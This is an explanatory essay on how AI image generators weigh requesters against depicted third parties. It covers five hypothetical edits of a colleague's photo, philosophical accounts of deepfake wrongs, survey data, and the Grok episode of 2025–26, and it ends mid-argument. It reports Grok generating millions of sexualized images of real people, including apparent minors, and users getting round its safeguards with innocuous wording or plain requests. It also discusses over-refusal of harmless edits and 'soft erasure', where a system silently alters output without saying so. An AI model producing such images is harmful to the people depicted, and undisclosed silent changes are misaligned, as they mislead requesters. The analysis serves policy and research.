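# When an AI image generator should satisfy the user and when it should protect a third party

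## Whose interests does a generated image touch, and where is the choice made?

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written description (a prompt), an uploaded picture, or both. Several of the large chatbots now include one, and people use them for logos, diagrams, product photographs, room plans and jokes. Google's generator, Nano Banana, had produced more than 50 billion images by May 2026, according to a Google analysis of 2.1 million conversations from the start of that year (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*).

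Nearly 80% of the conversations that the Google team classed as social or viral mentioned a person or asked for one to appear. An AI model labelled each conversation yes or no on this point, using the text and not the images, so the figure does not separate people who wanted a picture of themselves from people who wanted a picture of somebody else. Requests for pictures of somebody else are harder for a developer, because the person who feels most strongly about the result may not have asked for it.

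### The parties

The requester is the person who asks for the image. A third party is anyone who did not ask for it but whom the image depicts or imitates.

A real person depicted in an image has an interest in their likeness, the features by which others can recognise them. People are usually recognised by their face, but context can identify them too. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from the German company Black Forest Labs, describes tests of the company's FLUX generators for fake intimate pictures. Human labelers had to judge whether a person was still identifiable from the prompt, the input images or general knowledge. An artist has an interest in style, the recognisable manner of an artist or studio, as distinct from any single work or character. A generator can reproduce a style without copying any one drawing.

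A generated image affects the interests of the developer, which trains the generator, and the platform, which offers it to the public or hosts the images it produces. The two are often the same company. The image also affects later viewers, who see it without the prompt and may mistake it for a photograph.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by who was harmed and found that most harmed someone who had not used the system. Only 93 of the incidents came from systems that produce images alone, and press reports favour sensational cases such as deepfakes, so the study cannot show how common such harm is. Its point about accountability does not depend on frequency. A person who chooses to use a risky tool normally carries some of the risk, but here the user can benefit while a stranger is harmed.

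### From prompt to picture

Most image generators work by diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to real images, step by step, until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, write the noisy image at step t as

z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here z_0 is the clean image in compressed form, ε is random noise, and α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t rises. The picture is almost intact when α_t is near 1 and almost entirely noise when it is near 0. To make a new picture, the program runs this process backwards, starting from random noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until the image is clean. The prompt, turned into numbers, steers the estimate at each step so that the picture fits the words.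 Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) caution in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that this training teaches the network what is likely, given its training images, and that a likely picture may not be one that people find desirable or safe.

Some generators, including the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025, are instead autoregressive (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). They build an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

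Editing starts from a source image and an instruction. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) describes the basic method, which adds noise to the photo and then removes it under the new instruction. This involves a compromise, because more noise lets the instruction change more of the photo but may also alter the sitter's face. In ChatGPT's generator, the details of the uploaded photo become part of the conversation that the model draws on, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*.

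Editing a photo is more serious for the person in it than generating an image from text alone. A generator working only from text can show only people whose pictures were common in its training data, and they are mostly famous. OpenAI found that its 2025 model could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone, but it would have almost no information about how an accountant in Leeds looks. One clear photo supplies that information, and most people have one online. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, lists fake images made from someone's public photos among its privacy concerns. An edit also keeps some of the original photo's credibility, because the face, and perhaps the room and the light, are real.

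Editing is also harder to moderate. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, observe that nobody can judge an edit from the instruction alone. "Improve the image quality" is harmless for a holiday photo but less so for a violent or sexual one. A harmless photo and a harmless instruction can also be harmful in combination.

*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) recommends "explicit user consent" before any edit that preserves the identity of a recognisable person. That wording works when users edit pictures of themselves. When the picture shows someone else, the user has already consented by asking for the edit, so the recommendation protects the person pictured only if it means that person's consent.

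### Where someone's interests can get weight

A developer makes its first choice about third parties when it selects training images, before any request arrives. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists data acquired from other companies, work by paid contractors, usage data and synthetic images. The company filters out nude and pornographic material because a model trained on nudity can combine it with an otherwise lawful picture of a person. This selection also determines whether an illustrator's drawings are in the collection.

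The next step is usually preference tuning, which trains the generator further so that its images score higher with people or with a reward model. A reward model scores an image for a given prompt, and has usually learned to do so from people's choices between images. Safety training adjusts the same network to suppress chosen kinds of content. Black Forest Labs does this for both text prompts and uploaded photos.

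Once the generator is in service, its operator can check each request and each finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a system that uses two models to do this. A language model first compares the request with company policy. A second model then checks the uploaded images together with the instruction, and later the finished picture before the user sees it.

Rules on sharing come last. OpenAI attaches metadata recording where a picture came from and adds an invisible watermark. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models. These measures mostly help later viewers and do less for a person whose picture has already gone round an office chat, because viewers can know that an image is synthetic and still enjoy the humiliation.

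Some developers publish open weights, model parameters that anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's filters. Whoever runs the copy then decides whether to check requests and results. Black Forest Labs supplies filters and requires their use in the licences for its most capable open models, but it concedes that nobody can fully withdraw a model after release. Preventing harm from such models therefore has to depend more on the choices made in training.

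At nearly every one of these points, a company decides for both the requester and the third party. The requester takes part by asking, and can complain or go elsewhere, but the third party may learn of the picture only when someone forwards it. Companies also change their minds about what to refuse. In March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, described in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* OpenAI's move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm.

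### Five requests about one colleague

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague, taken from the staff directory, and asks for:

- (a) the same photo with a cleaner background;
- (b) a caricature for the colleague's birthday;
- (c) a realistic scene of the colleague's arrest;
- (d) the colleague in swimwear;
- (e) a portrait of the colleague in the manner of a named living illustrator.

Cleaning up a background is an ordinary edit. *REALEDIT* (2025), a collection of editing requests posted on Reddit, contains many that ask for the removal of strangers and other clutter. The requester gets a usable picture and the colleague probably looks better, but the picture could misrepresent the colleague if the edit alters more than the background. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues put 84 portraits through three open-weight editors with 20 instructions each,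 producing 5,040 results. Two AI models scored the results and found lighter skin in 62–71% of them, with the highest rates (72–75%) for Indian and Black sitters and 44% for White ones. Human raters also found differences between groups but saw much less lightening overall. On a scale where 3 means no change, their averages were near 3.2, while the AI models' averages for the same 500 images were roughly 3.5 to 3.6. The instructions also asked for far more drastic changes than a cleaner background, such as showing the sitter as a janitor or a wheelchair user. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no gender or skin-tone bias in how most models carried out most edits, although unrequested changes were more common in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men. The risk to the colleague in (a) is therefore real but probably small.

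Many requests resemble the caricature. Birthday cards and cartoon versions of photos both appear among the groups of requests in the Google data, and one participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, had ChatGPT turn a photo into an anime-style picture for a friend's birthday post. People also alter other people's faces out of affection. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), where participants edited photos that mattered to them, one request was to give a boy a smile. The office gets a laugh from the caricature, and the colleague may benefit most. Nobody will mistake it for a photograph, but caricature works by exaggeration, and a colleague who is sensitive about the exaggerated feature will not welcome the card.

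The arrest scene lacks that last protection. The requester may intend a private joke, or revenge. If the picture reaches someone who believes it, the colleague could lose their reputation and perhaps their job, and the viewer is also harmed by being misled. The amount of harm depends heavily on where the image spreads, and the generator has no information about that when the request arrives.

The problem with the swimwear picture is that it presents a body the software invented as the colleague's own, even if it deceives nobody about an event. Requests to change clothes appeared in 26% of the sampled Nano Banana conversations from India and 35% of those from Bangladesh. Many must be as harmless as the football shirts and shop-window fashion that also appear in the data. The pose, the cut of the swimwear and the framing determine whether this request produces a sexualized image, meaning one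 that shows a person nude, in sexual activity, or dressed or posed for sexual effect. The requester gains amusement or gratification, or possibly a picture the colleague wanted for a holiday invitation. The colleague may lose control over how others at work see them.

The last request affects two third parties: the colleague, who is depicted, and the illustrator, whose style is imitated. The requester gets a portrait without paying for a commission. The illustrator may lose that commission, though most people who type such a prompt would probably never have placed one. Requests to imitate an artist, a public figure or a fictional character made up 4.9% of US conversations in the Google sample, so requests to imitate artists must be rarer still, at least among those that name the style in words. Rembrandt, Dalí and Goya were the artists named most often, but the team searched only for the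 200 artists whom people look up most on Google, and a working illustrator would seldom be among them. Artists also disagree about AI image generators. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) found 137 different combinations of opinion among 252 artists in the United States. An artist may, for instance, welcome the tools but reject the business model of the companies that sell them.

### Comply, change or refuse

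A system can comply with any of the five as asked, comply with a changed image, or refuse. Changing the image gets less attention than it deserves, partly because of how researchers count results. Yang and colleagues record whether a system allows an edit, refuses it or returns an error. They count any edited image as allowed, even if the system has left out the offending part without saying so.

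Yet developers do train models to turn a bad request into a safe picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that learned to do this. On prompts written to provoke violations, that mode produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts, against 22.0% in the standard mode. Black Forest Labs' testers recorded cruder versions, in which a model ignored the prompt, cropped the image or obscured part of it. The arrest scene might become an obvious cartoon, and the illustrator's case might yield a loose watercolour in no particular artist's style. The requester still gets an image and the third party loses less, but the response is honest only if the system discloses the change. Seo and colleagues treat an edit that a system silently ignores or barely carries out as a failure, which they call "soft erasure", and a requester would find it hard to tell this failure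 from a safeguard.

An image generator also fails its user when it declines a request that would have wronged nobody. Measuring this over-refusal requires a judgment about who would have been wronged. OpenAI counts a refusal as excessive when the request complied with OpenAI's own policy. Yang and colleagues count blocked edits that they classed as benign, including requests to mask the sensitive part of an unsafe photo. These measures can give different results. When OpenAI launched its generator in March 2025, it did not allow edits to realistic photos of children, so a parent who wanted to add a birthday hat to a picture of their own child would have been refused. Under OpenAI's measure, that refusal was correct because the request broke its policy.

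## Why should someone who did not ask for the image have a say?

To judge whether a refusal is excessive, a developer needs to explain how a picture can wrong someone who had no part in making it. The obvious explanation is that the picture harms them. Philosophers disagree about whether harm fully explains the wrong, and they have argued mostly about deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures, video or sound in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did.

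### What harm explains

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to the victims of AI-made non-consensual intimate images, meaning intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person who did not agree to them. Some victims also leave online spaces because they fear harassment. In December 2025, users of X used the chatbot Grok to make thousands of sexualized images of women and girls. Other people's reactions can add to the distress. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. The replies included support and moral reflection, but also fascination with the technology and attempts to play down the harm.

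The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes extortionists who make a fake intimate image of someone and threaten to release it unless the victim pays. A credible threat is enough, even if no one else ever sees the image. Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, found that 14.5% of 16,693 adults in ten countries had faced a threat to release intimate images, whether real or fake. Using the same survey, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, found that 1.2% had faced threats involving deepfake videos, so fake videos were a small part of the problem in mid-2023. Image generators could change that, because the extortionist no longer needs a real intimate picture.

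Believable fakes such as the arrest scene do a different kind of damage. As more of them circulate, genuine pictures become harder to trust. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, add that a fake can force its target to publicly deny something that never happened. A label reduces these harms, but not the humiliation of a sexual image. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, points to a growing body of scholarship that places the central harm in making and circulating such images without consent rather than in fooling viewers.

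Harm also helps distinguish innocent fakes from bad ones, as any usable account must. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, thinks harm is only part of what makes deepfakes wrong, but accepts that it explains why a clearly labelled deepfake in a lesson about manipulated media may wrong nobody. Harm also comes in degrees, so a developer can weigh it against what the requester would lose.

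### A picture that nobody else will see

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a case without any of the usual harms. B uses a program to make a sexual deepfake of A from photos A put online, and the technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman claimed, without survey data, that most people would still think B had done something wrong. Yet most people do not condemn a private sexual fantasy about somebody, and Öhman could find no morally relevant difference between the fantasy and the deepfake, at least in a single case.

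A defender of the harm account might argue that B's attitude is the harm, because B comes to treat A as a sexual object by making the picture. Kirkpatrick answers with a variation in which a program picks photos at random and B never learns whose they were. In that case, A's life goes no worse in any way that A or anyone else could notice.

The defender can also reject the conditions. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) objects that a deepfake nobody could share is a hypothetical technology. Real files sit on phones that other people borrow, and a picture from a commercial generator has passed through the company's computers. For most practical purposes this reply is enough. A generator cannot distinguish a requester who will keep the swimwear picture private from one who will post it in the office chat, so a developer that cares only about harm already has a reason to refuse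 both. But the reply makes the wrong depend on data security. It implies that a careful requester with an offline computer would be doing almost nothing wrong, and it seems odd that good encryption should settle whether the colleague has a complaint.

### Authority over one's own image

Kirkpatrick argues that people have an interest in authority over the use of their image, and that B violates this interest without harming A. A trespasser who breaks nothing still wrongs the owner, and someone who secretly photographs a friend after promising not to still wrongs the friend. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick explains these cases by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Some things, such as being popular, are good for a person whether or not anyone owes them to that person. People also have an interest in the power to permit or forbid things, such as entry to their land, and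 Kirkpatrick holds that they value this power for its own sake, apart from any damage it prevents.

Kirkpatrick compares a synthetic film scene to a forged cheque. In the cheque case, A owes B £50 and means to pay, but B steals the chequebook first, forges A's signature and takes exactly £50. The debt was real and the amount is right, but only A had the standing to authorise the payment. In the film case, someone re-creates an adult-film actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and a synthetic copy of the actor's face. Kirkpatrick argues that the maker has forged a performance, even though viewers learn nothing false or private about the actor.

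On this view, an image made without a person's permission wrongs them as soon as it exists, and any distress or lost work it causes is a further wrong. If the person gave permission, making the image did not wrong them, even if it later harms them. Adding a watermark does not remove the original wrong, because disclosing that an image is fake does not make it permissible to create.

An authority over every use of one's image would be absurdly wide, so Kirkpatrick tests the view on four uses that seem to wrong nobody:

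- showing a hairdresser a stranger's photo;
- painting a celebrity realistically from a public photo;
- drawing a crude cartoon of a politician;
- looking at a yearbook photo during a private sexual fantasy.

The fantasy avoids the objection because it is a thought and creates no new object. Kirkpatrick classes the other cases as depiction. A painter interprets the subject and makes the picture with their own skill and labour, so the result is a comment about the subject. A deepfake, by contrast, is a simulation, in which software uses the person's facial data as raw material to make a performance that appears to be theirs.

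This distinction works well for a face-swapped film and badly for the birthday caricature. If the requester draws the colleague with an enormous chin, that is depiction. If the requester uploads the staff photo and the generator draws the same chin, software has processed the colleague's face, which suggests simulation. Yet the cartoon is not presented as something the colleague did, which suggests depiction. The opposite problem arises when a painter spends a month on a photographically exact nude of a neighbour. The painter does all the work, which suggests depiction, but the neighbour has much the same complaint as A. In both cases, what the picture shows and how convincing it is seem to matter more than whether a machine made it.

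Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share the intuition about private images and may see the deepfake as a technological extension of a fantasy. Kirkpatrick calls this disagreement an "intuition stalemate". The account therefore explains the wrong to people who already think B acted wrongly, but gives others little reason to change their minds. It also doesn't establish how serious the wrong is. Crossing the corner of a lawn and moving into the spare room are both trespass, and a developer who has to balance the colleague's claim against the requester's needs must know which of these the picture resembles.

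Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, reaches the same verdict on B from the narrower principle that recording sex requires its own consent, separate from consent to the sex. A couple secretly filmed in a rented flat agreed to the sex but not to the film. Benn extends this principle to altered pictures, arguing that photographers have always retouched and combined their work, so no sharp line separates a photograph from a doctored one. An ordinary photo can become pornography when someone adds sexual content to it or puts it where viewers will predictably treat it as pornography. The person in it then has a claim to be asked for consent. Benn thinks neither defamation nor privacy fully accounts for this claim, because a picture can wrong someone without making them look depraved, and a fake exposes no actual private moment.

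Benn's principle covers sexual images and perhaps a few other uses, such as advertising, so it does not restrict the birthday card. It assumes that sexual images require consent in a way that most other images do not. That is easier to accept than the idea that people have a general authority over the use of their faces, and Benn's principle is probably the better starting point for a developer writing a policy.

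### Women as a group, and the self that others see

Öhman's own solution is to consider the social practice as well as A and B. He holds that a private deepfake, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy. But most sexual deepfakes are made by men and depict women, and he argues that the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects in a way that sexual fantasy as such does not. His factual premise has some support from a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, cited by Benn, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those put women's faces on performers' bodies.

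Kirkpatrick objects that B would also wrong a rich and powerful man. Benn's objection, which matters more here, is that an injury to women as a group does not explain why the woman in the picture has a grievance of her own. Öhman's account is better at explaining why the practice is so serious. It also gives developers a reason to look at totals, since they can see a pattern across thousands of requests that no single requester sees.

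Two other accounts concern how a person appears to others. The philosophers Story and Jenkins argued in 2023 that people have a right not to have their social identity tampered with, because they need some control over their relations with others. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) defends a right to digital self-representation, under which others may not manipulate realistic digital versions of a person's face or voice against that person's will. De Ruiter would ask whether the person would object, whether the fake deceives viewers and what its maker intended.

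Both accounts fit the arrest scene. Story and Jenkins' account also explains why it matters if the swimwear picture goes round the office, even among people who know it is fake, because they may look at the colleague differently afterwards. But an image that nobody sees cannot change how others see A. Story and Jenkins accept this, and doubt that someone who makes such an image and guards it does anything inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick treats that as a flaw in their account, but it could equally be correct. Accepting it would do little to weaken third parties' protection so long as real generators cannot guarantee secrecy.

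### What the requester stands to lose

The requester can ask why a picture should be worse than a thought. Kirkpatrick replies that the picture is a lasting object outside the maker's head. So is a diary, and few people would say that writing a sexual daydream about a colleague in a locked diary wrongs the colleague. If the picture is worse because it is realistic, an obvious cartoon should be as acceptable as the diary entry. If it is worse because someone might find it, the objection is again about harm.

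Some private uses are more troubling than a diary. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* describes philosopher Paula Sweeney's example of John, who builds a digital duplicate of his former partner, Abigail, to keep a form of their relationship going. Sweeney thinks that Abigail, who knows about the duplicate, is in a sense trapped in a relationship she wanted to end. The article places such uses in a grey area where legal intervention may not be possible or appropriate. Sweeney's example also depends on Abigail knowing about the duplicate, whereas A in Öhman's example never finds out.

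Satire and art have a stronger claim to be allowed than private amusement does, even though they reach more people. Politicians who could veto unflattering pictures would block the effective ones, and a rule requiring consent from everyone depicted would end political cartooning. Two earlier studies that Umbach and colleagues review found that people judged deepfakes less harshly when they were entertaining or funny. Bosher, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, supports stronger rights for the people shown but would still protect freedom of expression. Bosher's proposal is that UK law give everyone an automatic personality right, with exceptions for such expression, lasting until 70 years after death.

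The third party also has an interest in free speech. Scholars cited by Umbach and colleagues argue that both political and sexual deepfakes can discourage critical speech. A journalist who stops writing after someone circulates a fake of her has lost more freedom of expression than a user whose prompt is refused.

*Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* (Sturino, 2023) works within a liberal framework in which the state may restrict conduct only if it harms others. Strong or widespread dislike is not enough. This helps a user whose requested image is merely in bad taste. But Sturino also argues that people have property rights in their own likeness, so a third party can still have a claim under this framework.

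A popular generator's refusals affect everyone who relies on it, and no legislature debated them, although a company that declines to draw something is not punishing it as a state could. The company also has a commercial reason to be cautious, because a scandal would probably hurt its business more than a disappointed cartoonist would. This caution restricts some people more than others. A constituent who wants to mock a minister may have nothing but the generator, whereas a minister who wants a flattering portrait can hire an illustrator. That is a reason to refuse commentary only in narrow cases, but a much weaker reason to allow the swimwear picture, which makes no point about anything.

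### What people object to

Surveys can test some of the philosophers' claims about what most people think. In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, varying who made the fake, what it showed and why. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making such content without their consent. They opposed sharing it even more strongly, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some found seeking it out more acceptable.

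The harm account would predict the extra opposition to sharing, while the opposition to making fits the views of Kirkpatrick and Benn. The opposition to making does not settle Öhman's case, because people who imagine a deepfake of themselves also imagine knowing about it.

In the much larger ten-country survey, the polling company YouGov questioned at least 1,600 adults in each country in May and June 2023. Umbach and colleagues described deepfake pornography to respondents as realistic fake porn in which AI swaps a performer's face for someone else's, so the answers mainly concern face-swapped video, not the full range of sexualized images. Only 28.1% already knew at least a little about deepfake pornography. Respondents rated various acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). When the victim was an ordinary person, the average ratings were as follows.

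| Act with the higher rating | Act with the lower rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a deepfake | Viewing one | 0.68 |
| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making a deepfake | 0.56 |
| Paying someone to make a deepfake | Making it oneself | 0.33 |
| Posting or sending real intimate content without consent | Sharing a deepfake | 0.27 |

People treated a fake as less serious than a real recording, but the gap was smaller once the content spread. The victim's fame made almost no difference. Ratings for paying for a deepfake differed by 0.03 points between a celebrity and an ordinary person. Women rated viewing nearly 0.6 points more deserving of criminal punishment than men did.

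These are opinions about criminal law, and a person can think an act is wrong without wanting the police involved. On a question closer to the moral issue, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake porn, without their permission. The median answer in every country was 1 (strong disagreement), and the means ranged from 1.4 to 1.8. This is fairly good evidence that people object to the making itself, because the statement did not mention sharing, although it also did not say that the video would stay secret.

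The figures on victims are harder to interpret. In the survey, 2.2% of respondents reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. Men were more likely than women to report that someone had made it (1.6% against 0.7%) and that someone had threatened to share it (1.6% against 0.8%), while the difference for sharing was not statistically significant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, describes such imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. Both findings could be true, because Deeptrace counted videos, and one actress may appear in hundreds of them, whereas the survey counted adults who knew about a video and were willing to report it. One Danish respondent wrote that it was hard not to wonder whether she was a victim without knowing it.

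### Six features of an image that matter

The first feature is identifiability. If nobody could connect a picture with a particular person, usually no particular person has a complaint. Benn makes an exception for pictures derived from a photograph, since a photo of someone from the neck down is still a photo of them. The person's claim is stronger the more the result resembles them, and may vanish if, say, only one pixel of the original survives. Someone can therefore still have a claim over an edited photo of them after the face has been changed.

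Kirkpatrick and Benn rely most on consent. Consent applies to specific uses, so a person who puts a holiday photo online has not agreed to everything that might later be done with it. Benn doubts that clicking "accept" on a website's terms counts as meaningful consent, and argues that nobody can consent to a sexual image on another person's behalf, not even someone who may make that person's medical decisions. A requester's assurance that the colleague agreed is therefore some reason to draw the caricature, but it is a poor reason to make the swimwear picture.

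Realism matters most in the accounts based on false belief and social identity. It matters less in those based on consent to a sexual image, since a recognisable drawing can still sexualize someone. All the accounts give sexual content some weight, but they differ on whether a sexual image wrongs anyone before another person sees it.

Publishing the image greatly increases the harm. Story and Jenkins argue that the inherent wrong begins at publication, whereas for Kirkpatrick publication makes an existing wrong worse. A developer has to judge how likely publication is and how bad it would be.

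People have more freedom to depict someone in a public role, because the conduct of a minister or a chief executive is a proper subject of argument. That freedom includes mocking what they do in the role. It does not justify sexual images of them, and fame made almost no difference to how the survey respondents judged such images. It also does not excuse deception. A cartoon of a minister in handcuffs is ordinary satire, but an unlabeled photorealistic version could pass for news.

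## What limits apply to sexualized images of real people?

A recognisable person shown in a realistic sexualized image without their consent has about as strong a claim to protection as a third party can have. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and Britain now accept this claim in some form, but they set different limits and put the duty on different people. Much of the recent argument stems from the large number of such images that users of the social network X made with Grok around New Year 2026. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (11 June 2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

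### How Grok's editor reached other people's photos

xAI develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs X. People can use Grok through a separate app and website, a chatbot built into X, or @Grok, an account that replies publicly when a user mentions it under a post. Pictures from the app and the built-in chatbot stay private unless the user shares a link, but @Grok posts its pictures publicly as soon as it generates them.

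Grok could generate images from August 2024, at first with another company's model and from December 2024 with xAI's own, Aurora. The changes that mattered most to third parties came in 2025:

- In March, @Grok began to make images from text.
- About a month later, it began to edit existing images.
- In July, a new model, Grok Imagine, replaced Aurora and was better at preserving the face in the original photo.
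- On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including pictures that other people had posted.

Each of these is an ordinary improvement for someone editing a picture of themselves. A person retouching their own portrait wants the face to stay the same. When the photo shows somebody else, preserving the face makes a fake more recognisable, and the button saves the requester from having to find and upload the photo. xAI had also introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on its website in August, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European group that investigates online platforms.

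X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" bypassed the safeguards in late December by using innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked. Both accounts could be true of different requests. The disagreement matters because a company has less excuse for a failure that anybody could produce by asking than for one that took ingenuity.

The companies began investigating on 28 December, the same day @Grok posted an apology for a sexualized image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. Three days later Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous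 nine days.

### What the companies changed in January 2026

On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. It also stopped users without a paid X Premium subscription from making images through the account. xAI told the Commissioner that on 14 January it extended the deepfake block to the app and the built-in chatbot, including for paying users.

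The paywall reduced the number of images considerably, and nearly all the remaining requests came from verified accounts, which had made only 22% of the images before, by AI Forensics' count. But a subscription is not evidence that the person in the photo agreed, and AI Forensics accused X of selling the capability instead of removing it.

Outside observers found gaps in the later block too. Conger and colleagues reported that @Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still let users make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that on 20 January Grok could still produce sexualized images of individuals. This seems to contradict xAI's statement that the same block covered every version from 14 January, though the block may have existed but worked badly.

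In AI Forensics' samples from X, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "unwanted sexual content violations" had dropped by about half, but did not give the baseline for that figure. xAI supplied no figures for its app.

The Commissioner also criticised the companies' preparations for the launch. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but never those of @Grok, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach an existing service. The Commissioner replied that posting the result in a public thread changes the effect on the person shown. xAI did foresee in its assessment that someone might use realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Beyond its existing safeguards, its main response was to limit how many requests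 people could make without logging in. That might deter a few anonymous criminals, but it does little to stop the many ordinary account holders who post the results publicly. After the alarm on 28 December, the companies took more than ten days to introduce their technical measures.

### How many images, and what counted as sexualized

Three groups measured the sexualized images that Grok produced on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times ran two AI models over a much larger set, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the original AI Forensics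 study, used a Google model to describe each of 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand.

| Study | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, sampled from about 4.6 million made between 29 December and 8 January | Realistic images of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; images showing sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
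| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Images of women that a model judged sexual | 41%, or at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, made between 25 December and 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53%, with no estimate of a total |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 3 million and 1.8 million. With a random sample of 20,000 images, CCDH's 65% should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. Differences in definition explain far more of the gap. CCDH counted images of men and children as well as women, and it counted all swimwear, including ordinary beach pictures.

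CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI tool may also have misjudged ages. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

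None of the studies could observe consent. CCDH looked only at the generated images, not the requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its count treats an invented woman in a bikini the same as a real woman whom a stranger digitally undressed. It would also include Musk's bikini picture, which he was happy to share. Bouchaud came closer by collecting 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Most were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. But only about a quarter or more of the 50,000 posts asked for an image, so the percentage describes how people used @Grok in general. AI Forensics' later brief calls all 50,000 posts requests for images, which the original study does not support.

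The evidence therefore supports the claim that there were millions of sexualized images, but not that there were millions of non-consensual intimate images. A large share probably were non-consensual, given who requested them and how many women complained. Even a small share would be a large number of images by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues compare the total with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

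Most of the people pictured were not famous. The Google model recognised a public figure in only 6% of Bouchaud's images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, reports that the targets of nudification (the use of AI to make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent) increasingly come from users' own social circles. Earlier research tended to miss these people because they are scattered, their pictures circulate less widely and the press takes less interest. A colleague is now a more typical target than an actress, and has no publicist or lawyer to get the picture removed.

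### Is the user responsible, or the provider?

X Corp. and xAI had no process for asking the people in the photos for permission. They told the Canadian Commissioner that they did not need one because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". In xAI's view, the user who types the request collects and uses the personal information. The companies added that users make such pictures for personal or artistic purposes, which would put the pictures outside a law about commerce.

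The argument that the requester is responsible, rather than the company, has some merit. The requester picks the target and is far better placed than any company to know whether that person agreed. Few people would blame a camera maker for a voyeur's photographs.

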